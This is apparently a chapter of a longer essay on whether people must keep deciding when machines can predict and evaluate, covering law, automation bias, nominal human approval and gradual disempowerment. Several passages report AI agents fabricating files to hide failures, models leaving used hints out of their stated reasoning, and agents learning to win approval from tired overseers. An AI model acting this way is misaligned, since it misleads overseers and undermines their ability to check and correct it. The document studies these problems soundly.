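The fourth premise of the argument for full exclusion is that nothing apart from prediction and evaluation requires a person to decide. This premise can be tested by considering a hypothetical machine that does both perfectly. Many common objections to automated decisions would not apply to it, because they are objections to mistakes. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, who could not get federal housing assistance in Arkansas because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody discovered the error until one conscientious person looked into the result. A machine that made no errors would not have flagged her, so nobody would have needed to check.

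Arguments from legitimacy, responsibility, dignity and self-government do not depend on mistakes in this way, so they might hold even against the perfect machine.

### Legitimacy

Governments tax, evict and imprison people. Philosophers call such decisions legitimate if the government has the right to impose them and not just the power. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* describes two opposite views of where this right comes from. One is that a procedure is legitimate if it produces good results. The other is that its legitimacy depends on how it treats people, for example whether they can understand it and contribute to it. Danaher combines the two because he thinks the first view alone could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and the second alone could justify a respectful process that clearly led to bad decisions.

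Anyone who holds only the first view has to welcome government by the perfect machine. David Estlund, a political philosopher, had already noticed that this view leads to rule by experts, since they know best how to get good results. He rejected expert rule because a government must justify its procedures with reasons that citizens can understand. Danaher applies this objection to what he calls algocracy, a system in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part in government:

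1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where a program assigns each item to whatever shelf space is free. Workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without directions from the computer. Danaher fears that something similar could happen with tax audits. He thinks that to treat taxpayers as equals, the government must let them examine and criticise the factors a program uses to pick out likely evaders, though not every detail. Just telling them that the program does this would not be enough. He sees three obstacles to this kind of scrutiny. Companies and agencies keep their programs secret, learned rules are hard to interpret,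 and new programs run on top of older ones until few people can follow the whole system.

The second premise describes how people build these systems now, and they could build them differently. A machine that explained its decisions and let people challenge them would satisfy much of the first premise. Existing institutions do not fully satisfy it either. Huq points out that an untrained defendant may find criminal procedure as baffling as any algorithm. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, repeats Huq's observation that American officials often give no reasons, for instance when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

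Language models can now write reasons for decisions in large quantities. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have a model draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence, which should cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would then sign or revise the draft. Applicants would get reasons, but these may not be the ones that led the model to its recommendation. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints into test questions and found that models which used a hint often left it out of their written reasoning. Invented reasons are a problem for legitimacy whoever writes them, and people invent them too. In one experiment, participants explained why they had chosen a photograph they had in fact rejected.

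*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of rights and obligations. If so, opacity might be acceptable wherever those rights were protected in some other way. The right to contest a decision seems the most important of them. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes such a right for individuals, modelled on due process. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) argues more generally that people need both a rational basis for trusting decision makers and a real ability to act on distrust, and that a guarantee of accuracy does not provide both.

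Citizens could have reason to contest even a perfect machine's decisions. They would need to know that it was perfect, and that it still was after its last update, without relying on the word of whoever runs it. They might also reject its goal. A taxpayer can accept that the program correctly identified her as a likely evader and still think the tax office should pursue large companies first. A second machine could review complaints about accuracy, but a complaint about the goal has to reach whoever can change it. If that is a machine which citizens can't remove or instruct, they no longer control their government. Legitimacy is therefore a good reason for people to keep authority over the system as a whole, but a weaker reason for them to decide every case.

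The legal theorist T. R. S. Allan argues that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on their taking part in its procedures as equals. Huq admits that he may not have a complete answer to this argument, but he does not find it compelling. His evidence is that American law rarely protects personal participation for its own sake, since most defendants take part in their trials through a lawyer. Allan could accept that this is what the law has protected so far and still think it should protect more.

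### Responsibility

When a decision seriously harms somebody, we expect a person to answer for it by explaining it, apologising, paying compensation or accepting punishment. A machine cannot do this in any way that matters to the victim, because it has nothing to lose. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the people behind a learning machine may not be answerable either. It seems unfair to blame them, because they cannot fully predict or control what the machine will do after it has learned from data. He called this a responsibility gap. If there must always be somebody to blame, and it can be neither the machine nor the people behind it, then a person has to make the decision.

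The perfect machine would remove part of this problem, since it would make no mistakes for which anyone could deserve blame. But even its right decisions would harm some people. When a hospital has one free bed and two patients who need it, the right decision is bad for one of them, and her family can reasonably expect somebody to face them and defend it. Danaher argued in a later paper that it might sometimes be good to let machines make such tragic choices, because this would spare people the burden of guilt and blame. Many doctors would probably welcome this, though the patient's family might not.

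The weakest step in the argument is the claim that no person can be held responsible for what a machine does. Courts have long made employers pay for harm done by their employees, and owners for harm done by their animals, without asking whether they could foresee each act. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. Under it, victims of a defective product do not have to prove that its maker was careless.

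Blame is harder to assign than compensation, but those who deploy a system can take much of it. Suppose a hospital board buys admission software that makes a wrong decision in 2% of cases, and the hospital uses it for 5,000 patients a year. The board cannot know which patients will suffer, but it has knowingly accepted that about 100 will each year. Its members can explain why they thought this better than the alternative, and resign if their reasons were bad. Government ministers already answer this way for thousands of decisions they never saw.

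Holding a person responsible for an automated system only works if that person has real power over it. A supplier, a hospital and a software operator can each blame the other two, so the law or their contracts must settle beforehand who is responsible for what. Under full exclusion, nobody can change or stop the system, so it would be unfair to blame anyone for what it does. The need for responsibility is therefore a good reason not to allow full exclusion, but a hospital can meet that need and still automate individual admissions.

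### Dignity

A prisoner who asks for parole may want more than a correct answer. He may think that if people are going to keep him locked up, one of them should at least listen to him first. The argument from dignity has three premises: society owes consideration to a person whose liberty or livelihood is at stake, only someone who can grasp what the decision will mean for that person can give this consideration, and no machine can grasp what it will mean.

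*The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024) defends something like the third premise. It argues that today's AI systems, however quickly they solve problems, are not conscious, cannot feel pain, joy, fear or love, and lack empathy and moral intelligence. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) also holds that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. If a future machine did have feelings, the argument would no longer favour people over it, although it is unclear how the prisoner could tell whether it had them.

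Huq replies that human decisions can be humiliating. An applicant for welfare has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, who may rank her in a hurry or simply dislike her. A machine might spare her this. Huq mentions an automated therapist that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. The second premise does not justify leaving decisions to a hurried official either, because someone who gives a file 30 seconds has not considered the person in it. This may be common in large welfare and immigration systems. A 2007 study of American asylum cases found that Colombian applicants in Miami won 88% of the time before one judge and 5% before another, which makes it hard to believe that both judges gave applicants the consideration they deserved.

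Huq also suspects that the wish for a human decision is little more than an aesthetic preference, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. Coglianese adds that many people already like dealing with machines. He reports that customers who have used eBay's automated system for settling disputes are more likely to come back than those who never had a dispute. However, much less is at stake in an eBay dispute than in a parole hearing. People have also become used to undignified treatment in the past, so they could get used to machine judges and still have lost something.

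A defendant might want a human judge because she hopes for mercy, meaning a lighter sentence than the rules prescribe. Huq answers that nobody can have a right to mercy because it is discretionary. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon can still have a right to apply for one, and a defendant might similarly have a right to appear before somebody who can show mercy. A machine could also reduce sentences in sympathetic cases, but whether this would be mercy or just a more complicated rule depends on the third premise.

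People disagree about which treatment is more dignified, so the argument supports giving them a choice better than it supports banning either kind of decision. In 2022 the White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a person "where appropriate". This makes sense for a welfare claim, where the claimant bears most of the risk if the official is less accurate than the machine. It is harder to defend when somebody else bears the risk. A defendant who chooses a human judge for a bail hearing may increase the danger to other people, and one parent in a custody dispute cannot choose a human judge without imposing that judge on the other parent.

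### Self-government

In 1861 John Stuart Mill asked what would be wrong with a despot who governed perfectly. Such a country, he wrote, would have "one man of superhuman mental activity" running the affairs of a passive people. He thought that people who never decide anything important lose the ability to make such decisions and even the wish to think about them. This part of his argument is a prediction, and it could turn out to be wrong if, for example, a machine left people enough smaller decisions to keep them in practice.

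In another version of the argument, self-government is valuable whether or not it improves anyone. Suppose a machine could predict exactly how every citizen would vote, and the government used it to replace elections. The same party would win, and nobody would have to go to the polling station. But the citizens would not have chosen their government, and voters would have lost the chance to change their minds in the booth. The argument assumes that making a choice has value apart from its result, and that an accurate prediction of the choice lacks this value. Most of us seem to accept this in private life, where we let adults choose whom to marry even when their friends would choose better.

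However, self-government can lead to worse results. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, whose drinking water had been contaminated with lead, gave up a very effective machine learning tool for finding defective pipes. Huq reports that the city did so under pressure from the community, and that the people who made the decisions instead found such pipes far less often. The residents were entitled to a say in how their city did this work, but even if self-government is good in itself, it has to be weighed against other goods, such as clean water.

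A community can also govern itself by delegating, as long as it can take the decision back. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, Schneier (2025) suggests leaving factual questions, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, to whichever machine answers them best. People would still settle conflicts of values, such as immigration policy, and machines could apply the resulting rules and send the hard cases back. As the previous examples show, the line between facts and values is less clear than it looks, because even a medical threshold involves a judgement about which mistake is worse. The distinction is still a reasonable guide to where self-government matters most.

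In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a country founded in 2030 in which elected people write the laws and a state-run language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can also ask it in advance whether an action would be legal. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a law, have to accept such a system. The principle of self-government gives this argument some support, because a judge who stretches a law overrides the people voters elected to write it.

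But the wording of a law leaves gaps, such as whether the town's ban on vehicles in the park covers the child's electric car. Huq notes that leaving the final decision to a person allows a law's aims to remain partly open, so that the law can develop, although he thinks other institutions could do this too. A legislature could in principle fill every gap itself, but if it has no time to fill thousands of them, Judge.AI will make law as well as apply it.

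### The case for a machine judge

Human judges also often disagree about sentences. In 1981 researchers gave 208 American federal judges the same 16 imaginary cases, and the judges agreed unanimously to impose a prison sentence in only three. In one case the average sentence was just over a year and the longest was 15 years. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, warns against comparing algorithms with an ideal world in which people don't discriminate. He also describes a British medical school that selected students in the 1980s with a program trained on earlier admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff had done so.

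*Chief Justice Robots*, by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019), makes the most direct argument for replacing judges with programs. He proposes a test in which a program and, say, ten average judges write opinions, and a panel of experts reads them without knowing who wrote which. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do, he thinks we should in principle accept it as a judge. It need not match the best judges, because most litigants don't get them either. The program would write the most persuasive argument for each possible result, then choose the result with the best argument.

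Volokh would evaluate an AI judge by its opinions, whether or not it really follows rules. He compares two imaginary machines, Judge Hal, which applies legal rules step by step, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of opinions and filters them. If experts found Robby's opinions more consistent with the law, he would choose Robby. He likewise treats a human judge's oath and sense of personal responsibility as means to fair and sound results. He would introduce the machines gradually, first as assistants and as arbitrators for parties who agree to use them. He thinks replacing most American judges would require constitutional amendments.

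The test measures persuasion, and the research on training with human ratings showed that a persuasive answer can be wrong. Volokh can reply that we choose human judges by similar means and have nothing better. This is fair for one judge who persuades one panel, but if a program's training taught it to exploit a weakness in its readers, the same error would appear in every court that used it, across millions of cases. Volokh thinks the main practical dangers are hacking and unexpected glitches.

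Even a perfect score would not answer the arguments from legitimacy or dignity. Volokh calls his approach a form of utilitarianism, in that he asks which kind of judging produces the results we want. Someone who thinks a defendant deserves to be heard by another person can accept every result of the test and still object. Volokh would require a constitutional amendment, which partly answers the argument from self-government because the public would have to approve the change by a large majority.

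Huq opposes a right to a human decision, but his support for machine decisions is limited. He would allow them where there are many similar cases and plenty of past data, as in welfare, hiring and bail, and he proposes that people subject to them have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He excludes decisions with an ethical component for the foreseeable future because he thinks machines cannot make them. That was easier to believe in 2020, before language models began to weigh written principles against each other. If he was wrong, his argument would let machines decide many of the cases he left to people.

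### What the law requires

The best-known right to a human decision is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the cases of contract and consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their own view, and contest the decision. A bank may therefore let software refuse a loan if the customer can then take the matter to a person. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that there is no guidance on how good that person's review has to be.

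In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made this rule harder to avoid. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles a system actually applied to their data, and that providing a complicated formula is not enough. This is close to the kind of understanding Danaher asked for.

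In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package it presented as simplifying EU law. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights, which campaigns against such changes, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that automation might then become lawful merely because a company's business model depends on it. The member states agreed their position on the GDPR part of the package on 21 October 2026 (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, 2026), but the European Parliament had not yet adopted one. Until the two agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

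Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI, such as systems for hiring, credit scoring or assisting judges, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 does not otherwise require a person to make each decision. The act's introductory recitals, which are not binding by themselves, state that AI should not replace a judge's final decision.

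These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the AI part of the omnibus, adopted on 29 June (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus On AI*, 2026).

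The United States has no general right to have decisions made by a person. In 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with such a rule in October 2025 because he considered its restrictions too broad. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve every target, so an officer might satisfy it by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

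### What the public wants

Public support matters here partly because rights depend on it. Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. He applies these criteria to the right to a human decision.

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked around 5,000 American adults which tasks AI should play a role in. About three quarters were willing to use it to forecast the weather, and 70% to detect financial crime. But roughly six in ten wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country, and nearly three quarters wanted it to have none in advising people about their faith. In a December 2022 Pew survey, 71% opposed letting AI make the final decision about whom to hire, and only 7% were in favour. These answers roughly match Schneier's distinction between facts and values,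 with hiring as a disputed case in between.

We can't tell from such surveys whether people would object to a perfect machine, because respondents presumably have today's systems in mind. Experiments that Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia published in 2022 come closer to answering this. Participants thought legal proceedings were less fair with an AI judge than with a human one. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave an understandable decision, and part of the gap came from participants' belief that human judges were more accurate. So some of the public's preference for human judges depends on how courts treat people and how often they are right, and better machines could reduce it.

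If the arguments from legitimacy, responsibility and self-government are sound, people ought to keep control of the goals that machines' decisions serve. If the argument from dignity is sound too, people ought to have a human alternative in some personal decisions. These conclusions are enough to reject the fourth premise, but they don't mean that people will go on deciding. Lawmakers can postpone a duty, as the EU did with Article 14, and individuals can give up a right. A borrower may believe that a person should consider her application and still consent to an automated decision because she needs the money today.

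## Human approval that decides nothing

A borrower who insists on a human decision may get one that changes nothing. Suppose software drafts a refusal, and a bank employee glances at it and clicks "confirm". He would have confirmed an acceptance just as quickly. His approval is nominal, because the bank would have made the same decision without him.

### What real approval requires

Approval is real if the person giving it would stop a bad proposal. She needs the right information, enough competence to use it, time to examine the proposal, and the power to refuse. If some proposals are bad, she should sometimes refuse.

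Time is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose a hospital's software makes 2,000 proposals about tests, treatments and discharges in an eight-hour day, and one doctor has to approve them all. She has 14.4 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can check 160 a day, and the hospital would need 12.5 doctors to check everything. If 20 of the proposals are bad and she spends ten minutes explaining each refusal, she has only about 8.5 seconds for each of the others.

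More time doesn't help if the software's summary leaves out that a patient takes blood thinners. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how hard it is to get the right information about AI agents, which produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Agents also sometimes hide their failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not find. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

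People may have the power to refuse in theory but not in practice. A doctor with a daily quota loses time whenever she refuses the software's recommendation. If her managers question every refusal but never an approval, she also takes a personal risk each time she disagrees.

A record of refusals is useful evidence but doesn't prove that approval is real. A doctor who refuses 3% of the 2,000 proposals at random stops 60 a day, but on average fewer than one of the 20 bad ones. And if the software never made a mistake, a careful doctor would have nothing to refuse. A better test is to plant bad proposals and count how many the doctor stops.

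Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent that writes and runs programs, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. But a blog called Hyrax reports that Anthropic also tested people on 1,053 dangerous commands, and they stopped only 143 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

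An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic was promoting it as a replacement for manual approval, so someone independent should repeat the test. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, although often this may be because they want something different, not because they found a mistake. The rejection rate suggests that people pay more attention to a few large questions than to many small ones.

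### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. In one flight simulator experiment, pilots received a false automated warning to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they had insisted in interviews that they would only reduce its power. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students watched a set of gauges, some with the help of a program that announced important changes. Students with the program missed 41% of the changes it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it.

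Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but even experts miss many of them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested readings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to below 50% among the most experienced.

Better software can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a particular kind of object missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A doctor checking software that is wrong once in a hundred cases is in a similar position.

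Language models have extended the problem to ordinary reasoning. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave distinguish this from using a calculator, where people hand over one step but keep control of the reasoning. They tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

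In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such questions. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the tempting wrong answer to about half the questions.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, its answer right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, its answer wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%.

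People did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time (about 51%, averaging the last two rows) than with none, so relying on it was not foolish. But they were poor reviewers, because they let through 80% of the wrong answers they saw. That figure may exaggerate the weakness somewhat, since people probably consulted the chatbot most when they had no answer of their own to check it against.

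In another of the experiments, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group. This gives some support to the objection, considered by Mitchell and colleagues, that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine leaves the user to evaluate the results, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Reviewers also rarely find out so quickly whether they were right.

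A reviewer who has 14 seconds to decide should often answer that she doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to say so when they have AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they earn more for accuracy.

### More work than the reviewers can check

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted code changes per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many proposed changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

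The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The table applies these percentages to a firm that used to produce 100 changes and now produces 310.

| Human review | Before: 100 changes | After: 310 changes |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

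People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The share covered by automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The share of changes that programmers later had to undo did not rise. Perhaps the automated reviewers were good enough, or perhaps many of the earlier human approvals had caught few problems. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss some defects and do not capture code slowly becoming harder to maintain.

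An approval without comment may also follow a careful reading, so some of the 146 may not be nominal. Changes the company labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, so at least some reviewers were still paying attention to them. The study covers a single company with unusually generous AI budgets, but any organisation that triples its output without tripling its reviewers will have to review a smaller share of it, review it faster, or let machines review it.

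### Losing the ability to object

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may gradually lose the skill to judge when to refuse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators who only supervise a machine get little practice at the work, yet have to take over when something unusual happens. Mitchell and colleagues apply this aspect of the "irony of automation" to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

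Medicine provides some direct evidence. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for finding bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found such growths 28% of the time before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. Patients and the tool were not assigned at random, so a heavier workload or different patients might explain part of the decline.

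Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. Most could still control the plane by hand, even if they had rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising failed instruments. This is a problem for supervision, which depends more on noticing that something is wrong than on manual control.

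Mitchell and colleagues also cite a brain-scan study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connections between brain regions. This is much less convincing evidence of skill loss, because the study had only 54 participants, they were writing essays rather than checking a machine's work, and less brain activity during a task does not show that a person has lost the ability to do it.

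Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that if developers train an agent on users' approvals, it will become harder to supervise without anybody intending it, because tired users will reward it for confident summaries that are easy to approve.

### The last step in a military decision

Armies often promise that a person will make the final decision to attack. In 2024, an Israeli intelligence officer quoted in *+972 Magazine* said he had spent 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender, and described himself as a stamp of approval. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said such systems were only tools for its analysts.

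More time might not have made his approval real. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that agents based on language models can leave a person with nothing real to decide, because the agents do the analysis that comes before the final decision. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. In one example, a commander thinks that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks an agent which one. The agent combines evidence from all available sensors, notices that a little blue in three camera images matches the hostage's clothes, and names the most likely truck. Such an agent can also send a drone for more evidence, decide which of two conflicting reports to trust, and choose when to consult a person. Its memory of earlier missions influences all of this.

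Suppose an officer then orders a strike on the other trucks. He gave the order, but the agent's choices mainly explain why those trucks were hit. Davidovic thinks that human judgement must at least be part of the explanation of an outcome, and that the officer's order does not meet this standard. She compares him to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer did not mention the man's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers, but the police officer's omission explains the mistake.

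One objection is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that people don't have to decide at every step. But the agent divides a commander's goal into smaller ones and revises them as the situation changes, so she thinks the intentions of its designers and the commander are too remote to explain a particular strike. She seems right about the choice between two trucks. The designers and the commander still influence what happens, so a military that uses such agents has not excluded people altogether.

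Davidovic takes seriously the objection that people could also supervise the agent while it works, but she doubts that anyone could follow so many rapid choices without the help of another agent. The supervisor would then be judging whether the second agent worked properly, not whether the truck is a legitimate target.

The prosecutor example also suggests a limit to Davidovic's argument. A prosecutor can ask whether the suspect has an alibi, and an officer with enough time could ask for the original images or for evidence against the agent's conclusion. Officers relied on other people to select evidence long before AI, although those people used their own judgement and could answer for it. The example shows that selection by somebody else does not always make the final decision empty, but it does when the officer cannot find out what is missing.

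Davidovic admits it is unclear how far armies have gone in using such agents. She considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, limits that a language model cannot reinterpret, and rules on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She calls a final signature without real judgement "window-dressing" that distracts from these measures.

### The moral crumple zone

A person who decides in name only can still be blamed for the outcome. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* explains that a person in a highly automated system may bear the moral and legal responsibility when the system as a whole fails. This may happen by accident or by design.

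For example, in 2018 Uber's self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her own phone. Investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and supervised its safety drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

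She deserved some blame, because she could have watched the road. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly even when they try. In a Volvo experiment that The Straits Times describes, almost 30% of participants let a partly self-driving car crash into an object. A hospital puts a doctor in the same position when it gives her 14.4 seconds per proposal and holds her responsible for each one. Her signature may even make patients less safe if the hospital's managers think it makes other checks unnecessary.

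### What it would cost to make approval real

Reviewers can record their own view, or their reasons, before they see the machine's proposal. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Designs that forced them to think, for example by making them choose first, reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least. Writing reasons also takes time. If the hospital's doctor spends one minute on a reason for each of the 2,000 proposals, she needs more than 33 hours. She could do it for the 100 most serious ones in an hour and 40 minutes, provided that someone has identified them correctly.

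Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to maintain their skills, and hospitals could similarly have doctors work without the machine. The results from the Polish clinics and the flight simulator make this sensible, but neither study tested whether practice helps people catch a machine's mistakes. If the machine is better than the doctor, patients treated during practice get worse care. Doctors could instead practise on old cases with known outcomes, which would take only their time.

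The doctor could instead check a random sample thoroughly. At three minutes each, she could examine 160 of the day's 2,000 proposals. If 20 are bad, her sample will contain 1.6 of them on average, and none on about one day in five. After a week she would have a rough idea of the error rate, and if she had the authority to switch the software off or have it changed, she would have real influence over it. But on an average day she would miss more than 18 bad proposals. Sampling therefore makes sense when mistakes are small or the hospital can correct them later, but it is a poor way to control air strikes.

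Planting errors is an inexpensive way to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security already does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Planting errors also makes them more common, which should help reviewers notice them, although reviewers may learn to find only the kinds of error that their employer thinks of planting. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend the method, warn that collecting data on reviewers' performance is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the data for other purposes. They also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, and separating reviewers from anyone who benefits from approval.

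Claude Code users often reject plans, which suggests that reviewers would stay more attentive if they were asked fewer and larger questions. If a hospital let software apply settled rules to routine cases, it could no longer claim that a doctor approves everything, but doctors would properly consider some decisions before approving them.

A hospital has to pay more than 12 doctors to get real approval of all 2,000 proposals. If it settles for nominal approval, it can pay just one and still tell its patients that a doctor approves every decision.

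## Pressure to hand decisions to machines

A hospital that pays one doctor to sign everything has lower costs than a rival that pays for real approval, and patients may not notice the difference. Competition of this kind could push people out of decisions even where their judgement is still valuable. The argument has four premises:

1. Machines make decisions faster and more cheaply than people.
2. Organisations that let machines decide outcompete those that do not.
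3. Institutions then stop depending on people, and lose a strong reason to serve them.
4. People find it hard to recover influence they have lost in this way.

None of these premises requires machines to decide better than people.

The pressure to skip human checks grows as machines improve. Suppose a software project takes 100 hours, 80 to write the program and 20 for a person to check it. Skipping the check makes the project 1.25 times as fast. If an AI cuts the writing to two hours, the project takes 22 hours with the check, and skipping it makes the project 11 times as fast. Speeding up one part of a process makes the remaining parts the limit on its speed, a pattern engineers call Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has this problem because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

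Even a small advantage can change who makes most decisions if it lasts. Imagine two investment funds that start at the same size and reinvest everything they earn. One has people approve every investment and earns 10% a year. The other lets software decide and earns 13%.

| Years | Share of the money that software directs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 66% |
| 50 | 79% |
| 100 | 94% |

The fund with human approval still grows to almost 11 times its starting size in 25 years. People direct a shrinking share of the total, although nobody has taken anything from them. The example assumes that the automated fund's advantage lasts for a century and that nobody responds to it. A tax that reduced the automated fund's annual return by three percentage points would remove the advantage.

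### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from single firms to whole societies. They think steady progress in AI would be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if no AI ever tried to gain power. Most accounts of an AI catastrophe instead involve a sudden loss of control.

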